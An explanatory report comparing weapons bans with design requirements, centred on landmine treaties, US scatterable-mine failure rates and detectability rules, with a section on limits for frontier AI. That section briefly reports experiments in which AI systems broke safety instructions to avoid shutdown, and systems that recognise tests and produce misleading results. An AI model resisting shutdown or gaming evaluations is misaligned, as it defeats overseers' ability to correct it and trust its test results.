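# Design requirements and outright bans as limits on dangerous weapons and AI

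## Bans, design requirements and the terms needed to compare them

Two international agreements set rules for anti-personnel mines, small explosives that go off when a person steps on or near them. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans these mines. Amended Protocol II, agreed in 1996 as part of the wider Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, allows armies to keep using them if they meet technical specifications. For instance, ordinary detection equipment must be able to find the mines, and those scattered by aircraft or artillery must contain a mechanism that blows them up after a set time. Rules on other weapons follow one of these approaches or combine them. Politicians, researchers and company executives have proposed both kinds of rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

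The mine ban came out of the same talks that produced the specifications. In 1996 the parties to the Convention could not reach consensus on a total prohibition, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) traces the Mine Ban Treaty to that failure in its summary, *CCW Amended Protocol II*. The states that later wrote the ban welcomed the protocol in the treaty's preamble and called on every state to ratify it soon. The UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS) reproduces the preamble in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*. If a state belongs to both agreements, the ban determines what it may do with anti-personnel mines, and the protocol still governs its anti-vehicle mines and booby-traps.

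### Four kinds of rule

A *use ban* forbids using a weapon but not owning it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned chemical and biological weapons in this way, so a state could obey it while stockpiling gas shells. As the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, recounts in *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 extended the prohibition to developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring these weapons. Both are *possession bans*, which forbid making, holding and transferring a thing, usually together with using it. The Mine Ban Treaty is also a possession ban. Its members must destroy their stocks within four years of joining, except for the few mines they need to develop and teach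 detection and clearance.

A *design requirement* allows a product only if it has, or lacks, a stated feature. Amended Protocol II requires every anti-personnel mine delivered by artillery or aircraft to have a back-up self-deactivation feature, meaning an essential part, such as a battery, that runs out irreversibly and leaves the mine inoperable. A *performance threshold* sets a number that a product must reach or stay under and lets the maker choose how to meet it. The same paragraph of the protocol requires that no more than 10% of those mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days.

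Few actual rules belong to only one type. The protocol's detectability rule is a design requirement because it obliges the manufacturer to put a detectable material or device into the mine. It also resembles a threshold, because it sets a minimum signal strength (that of 8 grammes of iron) and leaves the choice of material open.

Drafters also tend to write design requirements in the language of bans. Amended Protocol II prohibits the use of remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines "unless, to the extent feasible," they have an effective mechanism for destroying or neutralising themselves and a back-up. "Prohibited unless it has the feature" and "permitted if it has the feature" are the same rule, so the wording of a treaty is a poor guide to its kind. A better test is whether a lawful version of the weapon exists that an army could buy and use for much the same purpose. (The words "to the extent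 feasible" matter too. They leave each state to judge how much the rule asks of it.)

Some exceptions to a design requirement depend on how the weapon is used. The protocol allows an army to lay anti-personnel mines by hand without a self-destruction mechanism if it marks, fences and monitors the area to keep civilians out. The army must also clear the mines before it leaves, unless it hands the area to another state's forces that accept the same duties.

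Bans also overlap with design requirements because many bans define their object by its design. The Mine Ban Treaty covers any mine "designed" to go off when a person touches it or comes near. It exempts mines designed for use against vehicles, even if they carry an anti-handling device, which sets the mine off when someone tampers with it. The definition in Amended Protocol II is nearly the same but adds "primarily" before "designed". It is therefore easier to argue that a mine meant chiefly for vehicles, but which a person could also set off, falls outside the protocol than outside the treaty.

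Two other protocols to the Convention work similarly. The protocol on incendiary weapons covers munitions designed primarily to start fires or burn people. It excludes tracers, smoke shells, and munitions that add an incendiary effect to blast or penetration for use against military objectives. The protocol on blinding lasers covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, as at least one of their combat functions, and excludes blinding that is a side effect of some other lawful military use. It also sets a numerical threshold, since loss of vision counts as serious disability only below 20/200 on the standard eye chart. A manufacturer can design around these boundaries just as it can design around a technical specification. Where a boundary depends on purpose, outsiders have to infer what the makers intended, which is harder than finding iron with a detector.

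### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Most of the relevant design requirements for weapons are in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons or developed around it. Governments adopted the treaty in 1980, and it entered into force in December 1983. In the treaty's name, "conventional" excludes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* gives the treaty's other common name, the Inhumane Weapons Convention.

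The main text of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons mainly sets out how states join, amend and leave the treaty. Nearly all its rules about weapons are in five separate protocols. A state that joins must accept at least two of them and may add others later. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 126 states belonged to the Convention in July 2023, and each protocol had fewer members.

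| Protocol | Adopted | Subject | What it does | Parties, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect | Forbids using weapons that injure mainly through such fragments | 119 |
| II (amended) | 1996 | Mines, booby-traps and similar devices | Restricts use and transfer; sets design requirements and performance thresholds | 106 |
| III | 1980 | Incendiary weapons | Forbids attacks on civilians and limits attacks on targets near them | 115 |
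| IV | 1995 | Blinding laser weapons | Forbids use and transfer | 109 |
| V | 2003 | Unexploded and abandoned munitions | Requires clearance, record-keeping and warnings | 97 |

None of the five is a full possession ban. Protocol IV comes closest, but a state can build and store blinding lasers without breaking it.

This structure makes the Convention easy to extend. Any member can propose a protocol on a new category of weapon, and the ICRC describes this capacity to respond to new weapons and ways of fighting as an important feature. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it. It binds only the states that consent, so members can have different obligations. For example, a few states still follow the original 1980 version of Protocol II, which means two members can go to war under different rules on mines. The Convention at first applied only to wars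 between states. The 1996 amendment extended the rules on mines to civil wars, and a 2001 amendment did the same for the other protocols then in existence.

The members decide by consensus, so in practice any determined state can veto a proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports a recent example from the review conference that ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. Most participating governments considered the existing laws of war inadequate for autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it. Opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept the 128 parties from authorising such negotiations. The parties instead asked a group of government experts to draft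 a text in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

In 1996, after attempts to agree on a total ban on mines had failed, the parties settled on the technical specifications in Amended Protocol II, which all of them could accept. The states that still wanted a ban then wrote their own treaty. This complicates any comparison of the two approaches. States that accept a ban have often already chosen to do without the weapon, whereas a design requirement may have to restrain states that still want it. A better record for the ban could therefore be due as much to which states joined as to how the rule works.

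Two aims lie behind most of these rules, and both are older than the Convention. According to the ICRC's *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, the treaty applies two customary rules of war to particular weapons: one against indiscriminate weapons, and one against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury. The rule against indiscriminate weapons protects civilians, and the protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and unexploded munitions mainly serve it. The rule against unnecessary suffering accepts that armies will wound and kill enemy troops, but protects soldiers from injuries beyond what military purposes require. Protocol I is the clearest example, since a fragment that a surgeon cannot find on an X-ray is little better than a steel one at putting a soldier out of action.

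A design requirement is most likely to work when a weapon's harm and its military value come from different properties. A mine that still works ten years after a war maims farmers without helping the army that laid it, so the army loses little if a mechanism disables the mine earlier. When a weapon's purpose is to destroy eyesight, as with a blinding laser, no added part will make it acceptable, and governments can only forbid it, restrict it or leave it alone.

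### Three questions to ask of any rule

People who call a weapons rule a success may mean that states obey it, that others can confirm they do, or that fewer people get hurt. A rule achieves one of these without the others often enough that each needs to be assessed separately.

Compliance concerns only those who accepted the rule. A state outside the Mine Ban Treaty does not violate it by laying mines, although the mines do the same damage. A state that never wanted a weapon will comply with a ban on it without effort, so its compliance is weak evidence that the ban restrained anyone.

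Verification is how one party gets evidence that another is keeping a rule, and it depends heavily on the kind of rule. Using a weapon in war leaves victims and debris, while a hidden stockpile may leave no outward sign. An engineer can check for a required feature by taking a mine apart, but one compliant mine doesn't show that the rest of the stock complies. Checking a failure rate requires testing many mines under realistic conditions. Verification also depends on the institutions a treaty sets up. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty can demand an explanation from one another, and a majority of them can send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts. Amended Protocol II provides for annual reports and consultations but has no inspectors.

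Much of the harm a rule is meant to prevent can happen even when everyone complies with it. A mine that any detector can find may still kill someone who walks over it before the clearance team arrives, and an army that obeys the protocol on blinding lasers may still blind people with a laser used for another purpose.

### AI models, chips and the dangers at issue

The proposed AI rules mostly concern general-purpose models, which can write, program, analyse images and carry out many other tasks. These models consist of layers of connected processing units. A model's *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of the connections, which determines how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers produce the weights. In *pre-training*, the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text, images and other data,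 and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes errors. Further training then adapts the model for particular uses. An important method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, based on people's preferences or on answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. This improves results on hard problems but requires more computing each time someone uses the model.

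All this takes specialised chips, which developers gather in data centres. Pre-training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of them for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. This concentration of hardware would help anyone trying to enforce a limit, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Recent gains have come increasingly from later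 training and from extra computing at the time of use. Developers can also train a smaller model cheaply on the outputs of a stronger one, spread training over several sites, or publish a model's weights, which nobody can then recall.

Proposed limits on AI respond to three main dangers. AI systems can find flaws in software and write malicious code, and criminals and state-linked attackers already use them for this. They can also supply knowledge useful for making biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. The third danger is *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of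 that time lacked the abilities needed for this. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and noted laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also found that leading systems are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested and to produce misleading results. This creates a problem for verification that mines do not, because a mine works the same whether or not an inspector is present.

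## Mines that must destroy or deactivate themselves

Proposals to make mines disable themselves are much older than Amended Protocol II. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers contact mines at sea, which explode when a ship touches them. Both navies had laid them off Korea and northern China during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and mines that drifted away kept sinking fishing boats and junks after the war. China's delegate told the conference in The Hague that the mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians.

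Article 1 of the convention forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. An anchored mine may stay live while it stays in place, but it must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. One common solution was a switch held closed by the pull of the mooring cable. If the cable broke, a spring opened the switch and cut the firing circuit.

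The convention did little to restrain mine warfare in either world war. It applied only if every state at war was a party, and Russia had not signed, so in 1914 it did not formally bind anyone. States whose mines lacked the required mechanism had to convert them as soon as possible, but there was no deadline. Navies laid more than 200,000 mines in the First World War. Many broke from their moorings, and some were still live when they drifted into shipping lanes or washed ashore. The convention had no procedure for finding out whether the maker of such a mine had left out the mechanism or rust had jammed it. In the Second World War, navies also laid magnetic and acoustic mines, which go off when a ship passes nearby. The convention's design requirements cover only contact mines, so a navy could avoid the requirements by changing the fuze. The requirements still apply to contact mines at sea,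 because Amended Protocol II excludes anti-ship mines.

### The limits in Amended Protocol II

Unlike the Hague convention, Amended Protocol II allows for mechanisms that sometimes fail. Under paragraph 3 of its technical annex, no more than 10% of activated anti-personnel mines delivered by artillery or aircraft may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. In the treaty text that the ICRC publishes, self-destruction and the back-up self-deactivation feature must together leave no more than one activated mine in 1,000 able to function as a mine after 120 days. The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas.

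Suppose an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them arm. Up to 1,000 may still be intact after 30 days. If 1,000 are, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them, because at most 10 may still work after 120 days. Let *p* be the share of mines that fail to self-destruct, and *q* the share of those that then also fail to deactivate. The annex requires *p* × *q* to be no more than 0.001. If *p* is at its limit of 0.1, *q* can't exceed 0.01, so the battery must run out in time in at least 99% of the mines that fail to self-destruct. If fewer mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up can be less reliable. With *p* at 0.02, for example, *q* could be as high as 0.05.

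If the two mechanisms fail independently, *q* is simply the battery's ordinary failure rate, and a manufacturer can test each mechanism separately and multiply the results. But a fault that stopped the timer might also reduce the current the mine draws, and the battery would then last longest in the mines that had failed to self-destruct. A manufacturer who had measured a 1% battery failure rate in ordinary mines would then exceed the limit without knowing it. Dependence can also help, since a battery that dies in the first hour prevents self-destruction but leaves the mine unable to fire.

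The wording narrows the rule in several ways. Only "activated" mines count, so a mine that never armed is not a failure, even if it lies in a field for years. The limit of one in 1,000 covers only mines that still function, so it excludes deactivated mines, which keep their explosive charge. A separate article forbids fitting a self-deactivating mine with an anti-handling device that can still work after the mine has deactivated. The annex's limits apply to how the mines are designed and built, which is not quite the same as limiting the number of duds left after a battle. Anti-vehicle mines have no numerical limit. States could defer compliance for older anti-personnel mines for up to nine years.

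### How an American scatterable mine works

The United States built its scatterable mines before the protocol existed and used them on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War. Most came from Gator, a cluster bomb that releases anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines together. The Air Force version holds 72 anti-vehicle mines and 22 anti-personnel mines meant to stop enemy soldiers from removing the anti-vehicle mines. Marine artillery also fired shells containing ADAM anti-personnel mines and RAAM anti-vehicle mines.

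The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, studied the use of these mines. Its report, *Military Operations* (2002), describes how they work, based on an Army field manual. A mine must receive two arming signals at launch. One is usually physical, such as acceleration or the spin of the shell, and the other is electronic. Requiring both makes accidental arming less likely. The electronic signal also starts the self-destruction timer.

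A short countdown then gives the mine time to come to rest and the aircraft time to get away. When the countdown ends, the mine tests its own circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail this test and blow up at once. The rest become active and stay active until something sets them off or the timer runs out. Crews can usually choose a period of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, all well within the protocol's 30-day limit. The mines destroy themselves after 80% to 100% of the chosen time, so a field set to 4 hours starts to blow up after 3 hours and 12 minutes.

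If a mine does not explode, its battery should run out within 90 to 120 days. The Department of Defense says every US mine since 1970 has used the same design for self-destruction and self-deactivation. Its bomb-disposal teams still plan for failures. Their procedure for Gator duds is to wait 22 days, about 50% longer than the longest timer setting, and then normally to destroy each one from a distance.

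### The duds in Kuwait

The Department of Defense told GAO that self-destruction worked in 99.99% of mines and self-deactivation in more than 99.999%. The department based these figures on 14 years of proving-ground tests, in which none of almost 67,000 mines remained live. The armed services reported using 117,634 scatterable mines in the Gulf War. At a failure rate of 0.01%, about 12 would have failed to self-destruct.

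After the war, Kuwait's government hired contractors to clear the battlefield in seven sectors. An American company, Conventional Munitions Systems, took the sector around Al Jaber airbase, where US aircraft and artillery had laid concentrations of mines. It employed more than 500 people, including about 150 retired US military bomb-disposal experts. It reported 1,977 unexploded American scatterable mines in that sector alone, more than 160 times the number that the official rate implied for the whole war. The table compares the company's counts, as GAO reproduces them, with the numbers that the services said they had used.

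| Mine | Intended target | Used in the whole war | Duds reported in one sector | Duds as share of mines used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gator BLU-91 | Vehicles | 89,235 | 205 | 0.2% |
| Gator BLU-92 | People | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
| RAAM | Vehicles | 432 | 746 | More than 100% |
| ADAM | People | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| Total | | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% |

The RAAM row clearly contains an error. In its reply to a draft of the study, the Department of Defense cited this impossible number as evidence that the company had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of different mines. It also objected that GAO had mixed up mines with other unexploded munitions, and that a study of one war could not support conclusions about mines in general. The company had recorded the RAAM duds as a model that the services did not report firing, but its report included photographs of RAAM and ADAM duds, and GAO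 could not resolve the inconsistency. Military experts suggested to GAO that the mines might have malfunctioned, troops might have used them incorrectly, or US forces might have laid many thousands more than they recorded. The last explanation is plausible because the Army was unsure whether it had laid two minefields that are not included in any total.

Several facts support at least the scale of the company's count. Kuwait paid the company by the area cleared, so the company gained nothing by inflating the number of items. The Pentagon's programme manager for mines visited the operation and judged its techniques and records thorough and accurate. The Army later used the same data to estimate the cost of cleaning up battlefields. The Department of Defense offered no alternative figures. The discrepancy also remains without the suspect rows, because the two Gator types alone account for 1,046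 duds, about 90 times the 12 expected from mines of all types.

The mines might still have complied with the protocol, had it existed then. A failure rate of 1.7% is far below the 10% limit. For anti-personnel mines, the only ones with a numerical limit, the rate is 3.7% (1,026 out of 27,967). But both percentages are minimums, because they divide the duds from one sector by the mines used in the entire war. If each of Kuwait's seven sectors had held as many duds, the total would have been nearly 14,000, or 12% of all the mines used. That is probably too high, because the airbase was a particular target, but nobody gave GAO comparable counts for the other sectors or for Iraq. If the reported numbers are right, the ADAM mines would have far exceeded the 10% limit, but the RAAM figures give some reason to doubt those numbers.

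The count is even less useful for judging whether the mines met the limit of one functioning mine in 1,000, because the company recorded how many duds it found rather than how many could still work. A dud may have a dead battery or may never have armed. The company's former employees told GAO that they had treated all duds as hazardous. Some believed they had seen Gator duds explode more than a year after the war without anyone touching them, perhaps because of the desert heat. Such a mine may be dangerous without being able to "function as a mine" in the protocol's sense.

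Other military sources contradict the 99.99% figure. The field manual that describes the timer states that 2 to 5% of US scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. An Army study in 2000 put the failure rate of RAAM mines above 7% with short timer settings and above 10% with long ones. In a test of the Volcano system, which scatters mines from vehicles or helicopters, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way. Only one was a hazardous dud, and another 24 had not armed, so a high failure rate need not mean many live mines. The Army also suspended one production lot of ADAM mines that had failed a test.

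### What 67,000 successful tests can prove

A run of tests without a failure does not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose that every mine has the same chance *p* of failing, and that one mine's failure has no effect on another's. The chance that *n* mines all work is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

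Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run of *n* successes would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound.

For 67,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0045%, or about one in 22,000, which is lower than the one in 10,000 the Pentagon claimed. If no more than one in 22,000 of the mines in the Gulf War had failed, at most about five of the 118,000 would have been left over. A failure rate of 1.7% on the proving ground would have produced more than 1,100 failures, so the sample was easily large enough to reveal such a rate. Testing a million more mines in the same way would have lowered the bound but would not have made it more relevant to Kuwait.

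The formula assumes that the tested mines are a fair sample of the mines used in battle, under the same conditions. Army manuals give many reasons why this was not the case. Scatterable mines are less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides, vegetation and hard surfaces, and they can break apart on concrete. Between 5 and 15% come to rest on their edges, and RAAM and ADAM mines do not arm unless they settle within 30 seconds of landing. In Kuwait, Marines found that blowing sand covered mines on the surface and exposed buried ones. The difference between the proving ground and the battlefield is the best documented explanation for the gap, although errors in the company's count may have widened it.

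The discrepancy probably also arose partly because the proving-ground result was that no *live* mines remained, whereas the company in Kuwait counted every mine it found. In separate Gator tests, 97% of the anti-vehicle mines and 95% of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing went on to arm. At those rates, about 4,000 of the Gator mines dropped in 1991 would have landed intact but never armed. That is twice the number of duds in the company's report, even without counting mines that armed and failed to self-destruct. Mines that never armed would not count as failures under the protocol, but a farmer or a clearance team cannot tell them from live ones by looking.

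The 3/*n* rule also shows roughly how many mines must be tested to check compliance. About 30 tests without a failure support a claim that no more than 10% of mines fail to self-destruct. Supporting the limit of one functioning mine in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such tests, and the testers have to wait 120 days for the result. Stricter claims soon become impractical to test. The Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* of January 2020 put the chance that a US mine would still be active after its set period at 6 in one million. Supporting that figure directly would take 500,000 tests without a failure. With fewer, the department would have to calculate it from the failure rates of separate parts, which again raises the question of whether those parts fail independently.

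### Soldiers' doubts and danger to civilians

GAO found no evidence that American mines caused enemy losses in the Gulf War. The services attributed 81 of their 1,364 casualties to mines, but none to American ones, although many records were too vague to rule them out. According to after-action reports, US commanders were reluctant to use scatterable mines where their own troops might have to go. Pilots flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting where the mines had landed, and during the ground offensive some units found themselves in Gator minefields they had not known about.

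In 1997 Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the Mine Ban Treaty, reported the same distrust within the Pentagon. Timothy Connolly, a former senior defence official, said many officers had told him privately that they would never use scatterable mines in their own areas of operations because they would not trust the mechanism with soldiers' lives. According to court documents cited by Human Rights Watch, 40% of the anti-personnel mines in another American system, the Modular Pack Mine System, were hazardous duds. The manufacturer stopped production in 1993 after making 50,000 of a planned 183,000 mines.

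A more basic objection applies even if every mechanism works. A group of retired officers who advised the ICRC in 1996 argued that aircraft and artillery can scatter very large numbers of mines without any marking, and that civilians would be trapped among them. The group expected many casualties in the first days after such an attack, before the mines self-destruct. Supporters of self-destructing mines reply that the worst harm from mines comes years after a war, when the army that laid them has gone. Both arguments can be right, since they concern different periods. The protocol's numerical limits address the later years. The protocol relies on other duties while the mines are active, such as warning civilians and recording where the mines are.

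### US policy, Ukraine and Iran

American governments have repeatedly changed where US forces may use anti-personnel mines, but have been fairly consistent about how the mines must work. In 1996 President Clinton limited anti-personnel mines that don't self-destruct to Korea and to training in mine clearance. Since 2011 US policy has ruled out "persistent" mines, which neither self-destruct nor self-deactivate, even in Korea. In 2014 President Obama restricted the remaining anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula. According to Just Security's *U.S. Edges Landmine Treaty Path*, officials disclosed during Obama's policy review that US forces had used only one anti-personnel munition since 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002.

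The first Trump administration lifted the geographical restriction in January 2020 but kept the ban on persistent mines. It argued that self-destruction and self-deactivation features let US forces use mines responsibly, so commanders should not have to do without such mines. The Biden administration restored the restriction in 2022, with an exception for Korea. Landmine Monitor's *United States* notes that the 2022 policy, unlike its predecessor, did not exempt mines with these features. For two years, the US government treated anti-personnel mines outside Korea much as the Mine Ban Treaty does, as unacceptable even with such features.

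In November and December 2024 the United States announced that it would supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a step that Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes as a "limited exception" to the US policy against transfers. Supporters of the transfer called these mines safer because they self-destruct, according to *Issue Brief US Policy Landmines* from FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington. Ukraine could not lawfully accept them because it belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty, which makes no exception for mines that self-destruct. In July 2025 Ukraine told the other members that it was suspending the treaty's operation, and they replied that the treaty does not permit this. By then several of Russia's other neighbours were withdrawing from the treaty altogether.

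The age of the American stock is another problem. According to Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*, the United States last produced these mines in 1997, and their failure rates are now unpredictable and often unknown. Tests on new mines are weak evidence of how well batteries and circuits work after nearly thirty years in storage.

Russia has used its own self-destructing mines in Ukraine since 2022. Rockets scatter the POM-3, an anti-personnel mine with a seismic sensor that responds to footsteps and a timer that should destroy it within about a day. Until then it is especially dangerous to clearance teams, because they can set it off by walking towards it. Russia is a party to Amended Protocol II but not to the Mine Ban Treaty, so it may lawfully use such mines if it follows the protocol's technical limits and other rules. It has also hand-laid large numbers of anti-personnel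 mines without timers, which the protocol allows only in marked and guarded areas.

On December 2, 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the president had rescinded the 2022 policy. The interim rules of the Department of War (2025), as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense, again let US forces use anti-personnel mines anywhere in the world. Regional commanders can authorise them in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. Every mine must self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up self-deactivation feature. This requirement goes further than the protocol in covering anti-vehicle mines and all mines laid by hand. But the interim rules set no maximum failure rate of their own. They require the armed forces to monitor the reliability of stored mines, but don't set a level at which a batch must be withdrawn.

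In March 2026, during the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, photographs showed what appeared to be American Gator mines near the Iranian city of Shiraz. TRT World (2026) reported that four munitions specialists consulted by *The Washington Post* had identified them as BLU-91/B anti-vehicle mines. US forces were last confirmed to have used scatterable anti-vehicle mines in 1991. *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*, by CBS News, cites Iranian state media reports that several people had died and that some of the devices had exploded after people handled them. CBS News could not verify the images. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) adds that some of the mines lay close to a missile base, which would have been a plausible military target.

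If these accounts are accurate, the protocol's numerical limits would not have helped. They do not apply to anti-vehicle mines, and the deaths came so soon that the mines' timers may still have been running. In its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked whether US forces had also dropped anti-personnel mines, whether they had warned civilians, and what precautions they had taken in case the mines failed. It also asked what the current US landmine policy was. Hegseth's review had been due to recommend a new policy by early March.

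## Mines and fragments that must be detectable

Amended Protocol II also forbids armies to use anti-personnel mines that ordinary detection equipment cannot find. A manufacturer can meet this requirement by putting a few grammes of steel in each mine, without relying on a timer or a battery.

### Why plastic mines are hard to find

A metal detector passes a rapidly changing current through a coil, which creates a changing magnetic field in the ground below. The field drives small circulating currents, called eddy currents, in any metal it reaches. These currents create their own weak field, which the detector picks up and converts into a sound. Plastic, wood and explosives barely conduct electricity, so they produce almost no signal.

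Weapons designers soon exploited detectors' reliance on metal. By 1942 Allied engineers were using portable detectors in North Africa, and Germany introduced the Schü-mine 42, a wooden box of explosive whose only metal was in its fuze. Later designs used plastic. The American M14, a blast mine less than 6 cm across, contains almost no metal apart from a tiny steel firing pin. After the Falklands War of 1982, British engineers began to clear the plastic mines that Argentine forces had laid, but stopped after several engineers were injured. They fenced off the minefields instead, and clearance teams did not finish the work until 2020.

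A metal detector sensitive enough to find a firing pin also reacts to nails, shell splinters and some kinds of soil. In Cambodia, clearance teams dug up more than 200 million objects between 1992 and 1998, and less than 0.3% were explosive.

A rough calculation shows how much a little more metal helps. For compact pieces of the same metal, the signal is roughly proportional to the mass *m*. It weakens with distance twice, once as the coil's field spreads down to the metal and again as the metal's field spreads back up. If the metal lies at a distance *d* below the centre of a round coil of radius *R*, then approximately:

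signal ∝ *m* / (*R*² + *d*²)³

A metal detector with a coil of radius 12 cm gets the same signal from half a gramme of metal 5 cm below the coil as from 8 grammes about 17 cm below it. At equal depth, the larger piece gives a signal sixteen times as strong. A team that knows every mine contains 8 grammes of metal can turn down the detector's sensitivity and ignore much of the small scrap.

### The 8-gramme rule

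Paragraph 2 of the protocol's technical annex requires mines to give a signal equivalent to that of at least 8 grammes of iron "in a single coherent mass". Eddy currents have to circulate within one piece of metal, so 8 grammes of filings scattered through a plastic case would give a weaker signal than a solid lump.

Manufacturers must build the detectable material or device into any anti-personnel mine produced after January 1, 1997. An army may use older mines if it attaches the material "in a manner not easily removable" before laying them. The United States, for example, glued steel washers to the bases of its stored M14s. A related article bans mechanisms designed to set off a mine when someone passes an ordinary detector over it. Without this ban, a mine could meet the detectability requirement and still be designed to kill the person using the detector.

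Making mines detectable reduces their military value somewhat, since the enemy can find them too. But attacking troops usually break through a minefield with explosive charges, ploughs or rollers, because searching by hand under fire is too slow. Detectability also helps the army that laid the mines when its own engineers have to remove them.

The rule does not cover anti-vehicle mines. At a meeting of the protocol's members in November 2007, a representative of UNMAS argued that these mines should also be detectable. The United States said at the same meeting that its policy already required all its mines to be detectable.

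The annex also does not define "commonly-available" detection equipment. When Russia joined, it declared that it understood the phrase to mean suitable equipment available in Russia. On that reading, a mine could comply even if the detectors that clearance teams use elsewhere were worse at finding it. The comparison with 8 grammes of iron limits this problem because the physical benchmark is the same for everyone.

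### Fragments that X-rays cannot find

Protocol I of 1980 has a similar purpose, but protects the wounded rather than people walking over old minefields. Its single sentence forbids any weapon whose primary effect is to injure by fragments that "escape detection by X-rays" in the human body. Steel shows up clearly on an X-ray because its atoms absorb the rays far more strongly than the lighter atoms in flesh. Wood and most plastics consist mostly of the same light atoms as flesh, so a surgeon may not see them. Glass usually does show up, although it is often given as an example of an undetectable material.

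Protocol I is a ban on use, but it works much like a design requirement, since an army can use a similar weapon with steel fragments. The words "primary effect" narrow the ban considerably. A plastic mine may drive pieces of its casing into a victim's leg, but it injures mainly by blast, so the protocol does not forbid it. The same reasoning applies to an American version of the Small Diameter Bomb, whose designers replaced the steel case with carbon fibre so that fewer fragments would fly far enough to hit bystanders.

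There is no well-documented case since 1980 of an army using a weapon built mainly to injure with undetectable fragments. But such weapons have few military advantages anyway. Steel is about six times as dense as a typical plastic. Air slows a fragment in proportion to its cross-section divided by its mass, so a plastic fragment of the same size and shape loses its speed in roughly a sixth of the distance. Artillery shells also need strong casings to survive being fired, and steel casings already supply fragments. Protocol I may have discouraged some experiments, but these disadvantages are enough to explain the lack of documented use. They probably also help explain why more states have accepted Protocol I than any of the other four protocols.

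### What one mine can prove

Detectability is among the easiest design requirements to check. Once a mine is safe to handle, an engineer can pass a detector over it and compare the signal with that of an 8-gramme piece of iron at the same distance. This takes minutes, while checking the limits on self-destruction and self-deactivation can take months. Detectability also depends little on chance, so if a factory builds a steel ring into every mine of a model, one sample is good evidence about the others.

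The protocol makes the test more useful by requiring markings. An army may not use a mine produced after the protocol took effect in December 1998 unless it bears the country of origin, the month and year of production, and a serial or lot number. If a clearance team finds a mine that fails the test and is marked 2005, the date shows that its manufacturer broke the rule.

It is harder to judge whether older mines break the rule. An M14 without a washer may have been in the ground since before the protocol existed, and several members, including France and South Korea, declared on joining that they did not have to replace mines already laid. A missing washer on a stored mine doesn't prove a violation either, because an army may wait to attach it until just before laying the mine. Field evidence is also skewed, since detectors are most likely to miss the mines that break the rule. Teams may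 find those only with dogs, by prodding the soil or after an accident.

### The nine-year deferral

States with large stocks of old mines could postpone compliance for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force, until December 3, 2007. For the detectability requirement, the deferral applied only to mines produced before 1997. States could keep using these undetectable mines during the deferral but had to minimise that use as far as feasible, and they could not defer the ban on transferring them.

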